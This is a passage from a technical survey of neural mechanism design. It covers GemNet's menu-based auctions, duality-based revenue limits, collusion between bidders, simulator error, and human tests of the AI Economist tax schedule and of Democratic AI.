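Guo and colleagues show how much revenue the restricted design can lose. Half the time, bidder 1 values the item at 1 and bidder 2 values it at 0. The other half, bidder 1 values it at 0.5 and bidder 2 at a tiny positive amount. The seller should charge bidder 1 a price of 1 when bidder 2 bids 0, and 0.5 when bidder 2 bids the tiny amount, which earns 0.75 on average. The restricted design can't do this, because a higher bid from bidder 2 can never lower bidder 1's price. It earns at most about 0.5, a third less.

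GemNet, by Wang, Jiang and Parkes (2024), avoids this loss by offering each bidder a menu of bundles and prices that depends only on the other bids. The bidder gets the option that is best according to its own bid, so it has no reason to lie. Two bidders may choose the same item, so after training, GemNet raises some prices until this can't happen. It checks a grid of bids and adds a safety margin to cover the bids in between.

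Menus can represent any honest auction in principle, so GemNet's main drawback is the computation it needs. The grid grows exponentially with the number of bidders and items. For two bidders and two items, each pricing problem would have about 549,000 on/off variables without shortcuts, which Wang and colleagues cut to 28 on average. *BundleFlow* (2025), which learns menus for a single bidder who values items in combination, identifies the computation needed for this price correction as the main obstacle to handling several such bidders. Outside auctions, *MenuNet* (2026) uses menus to guarantee honesty in matching markets, which assign people to places without prices.

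GemNet gives up little revenue. With three bidders and three items, it earned 1.675, compared with 1.681 for the better of RegretNet and RegretFormer. With two bidders and five items, the gap was wider, 2.31 to 2.44, but some of it is probably not real, because RegretFormer's search can miss profitable deviations. In a RegretFormer auction of that size with revenue of 2.46, You et al. found a deviation gain of 0.04255, where RegretFormer's own search had found 0.00154.

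*Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*, by Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026), gives an upper limit on the revenue of any honest auction. The method puts a weight on each honesty constraint, and any weights that satisfy a balance condition give a valid limit. A neural network searches for weights that make the limit tight, and its design ensures the condition always holds, so imperfect training only makes the limit looser. GemNet's revenue is within 1.8% of the limit for two bidders and two items, and within 3.7% for three bidders and two items.

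An auction whose reported revenue exceeds this limit must have profitable lies, even if no search has found them. In one small auction where the limit and the true optimum are both 12.740, RegretNet's reported revenue was 12.805. Revenue below the limit does not rule out profitable lies. In a variant of that auction with an optimum of 6.722, RegretNet earned only 6.680 and still had a deviation gain of about 0.009.

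These limits assume that bidders' values are independent and that a bundle is worth the sum of its items. For values that aren't uniformly distributed, the limit needs a correction that is large on coarse grids.

### Groups that deviate together

Even if we solve every deviation subproblem exactly, we have only checked deviations by one agent at a time. In a second-price auction, no bidder can gain by lying on its own. But suppose two bidders value an item at 100 and 80 dollars. If the second agrees to bid nothing, the first pays 0 instead of 80 dollars and can give the second 40 dollars for its help. The seller loses 80 dollars, and a search for individual lies would never find the agreement. The second bidder also has no reason to break it, because it would have to pay 100 dollars to win.

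A designer can test for a pact between two agents by training one program to control both and maximise their total reward, but the number of tests grows quickly. With ten agents and three types each, pairs add 405 joint reports to the 30 individual ones for each list of true types, and larger groups bring the total to more than a million. A sensible designer would test the groups most likely to cooperate, such as cars from one manufacturer.

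### Simulators that are wrong

An exact solution rules out profitable deviations only in the simulator. In the two-road example from the section on training losses, nine of ten drivers use the road that can get congested and one uses the road that always takes 1 in the simulator, so nobody gains by switching. If the second road really takes 1.2, its driver can save 0.2 by switching, and no search in the simulator would reveal this deviation.

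If the simulator's estimate of an agent's return is off by at most η for every policy, the true deviation gain can exceed the simulated one by up to 2η, because the simulator may overestimate the return from complying and underestimate the return from deviating. Small errors add up over time, so a reward error of 0.01 per step gives an η of up to 1 when γ is 0.99. The designer should therefore repeat the search in several versions of the simulator and accept a mechanism only if the gain stays small in all of them.

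### People who don't best-respond

A deviation gain of zero means that an agent gains nothing by disobeying, but it may not lose anything either. In Garrido-Merchán's version of Chicken, a driver whom the best mediator tells to swerve expects a payoff of 4.67 whether it swerves or dares. If drivers in this position choose at random, average welfare falls from 10.5 to 6. Recommending joint swerving 40% of the time instead of 50% lowers welfare to 10.2 if everyone obeys, but a driver told to swerve then loses 0.29 by daring. A designer who expects people to be careless should accept the lower welfare in exchange for this margin.

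Only a test with people can show how people behave under a mechanism. Zheng and colleagues tested a tax schedule from the AI Economist on US workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers played a simplified version of the building game in groups of four, earning about $20 an hour on average. Each group was to play four five-minute episodes in random order: one without taxes, one under the US schedule, one under the Saez schedule, and one under the AI schedule.

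The game differed from the simulation in several ways. Zheng and colleagues removed trade because they found no usable interface for it. They also counted only building as labour, and divided the income thresholds of the tax brackets by three because people produced less than the trained agents.

The AI tax schedule did about as well as the Saez and US schedules on equality times productivity, and significantly better than no taxes. It did significantly better than all three on a measure that gives more weight to people with less money. Each result comes from a different batch of about 50 to 60 participants. The analysis excludes 14 of the 125 episodes because their output was very low. This was meant to remove connection failures and idle players, but it could also hide episodes in which a tax discouraged people from working.

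People also blocked others from reaching wood and stone and trapped them in corners, which the trained agents had not learned to do. Zheng and colleagues think the lack of trade explains part of this behaviour. The tax schedule still performed well, but it had not been trained against such behaviour, and people had little time to find a loophole in a few short episodes.

Koster and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, studied an online game in which players with unequal amounts of money chose how much to put into a shared fund, which grew before a rule divided it among them. The researchers trained simulated players to imitate people from earlier games, then used reinforcement learning to find a rule that would win the players' votes. The learned rule partly made up for the unequal starting amounts and gave little to those who contributed little. When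 new groups of people played under this rule and under human-designed rules, a majority voted for the learned one. But the simulated players copied what people had done under earlier rules, so they might not have found a new way to exploit this one. A designer would still need to train fresh, self-interested agents against the finished rule to look for such exploits.
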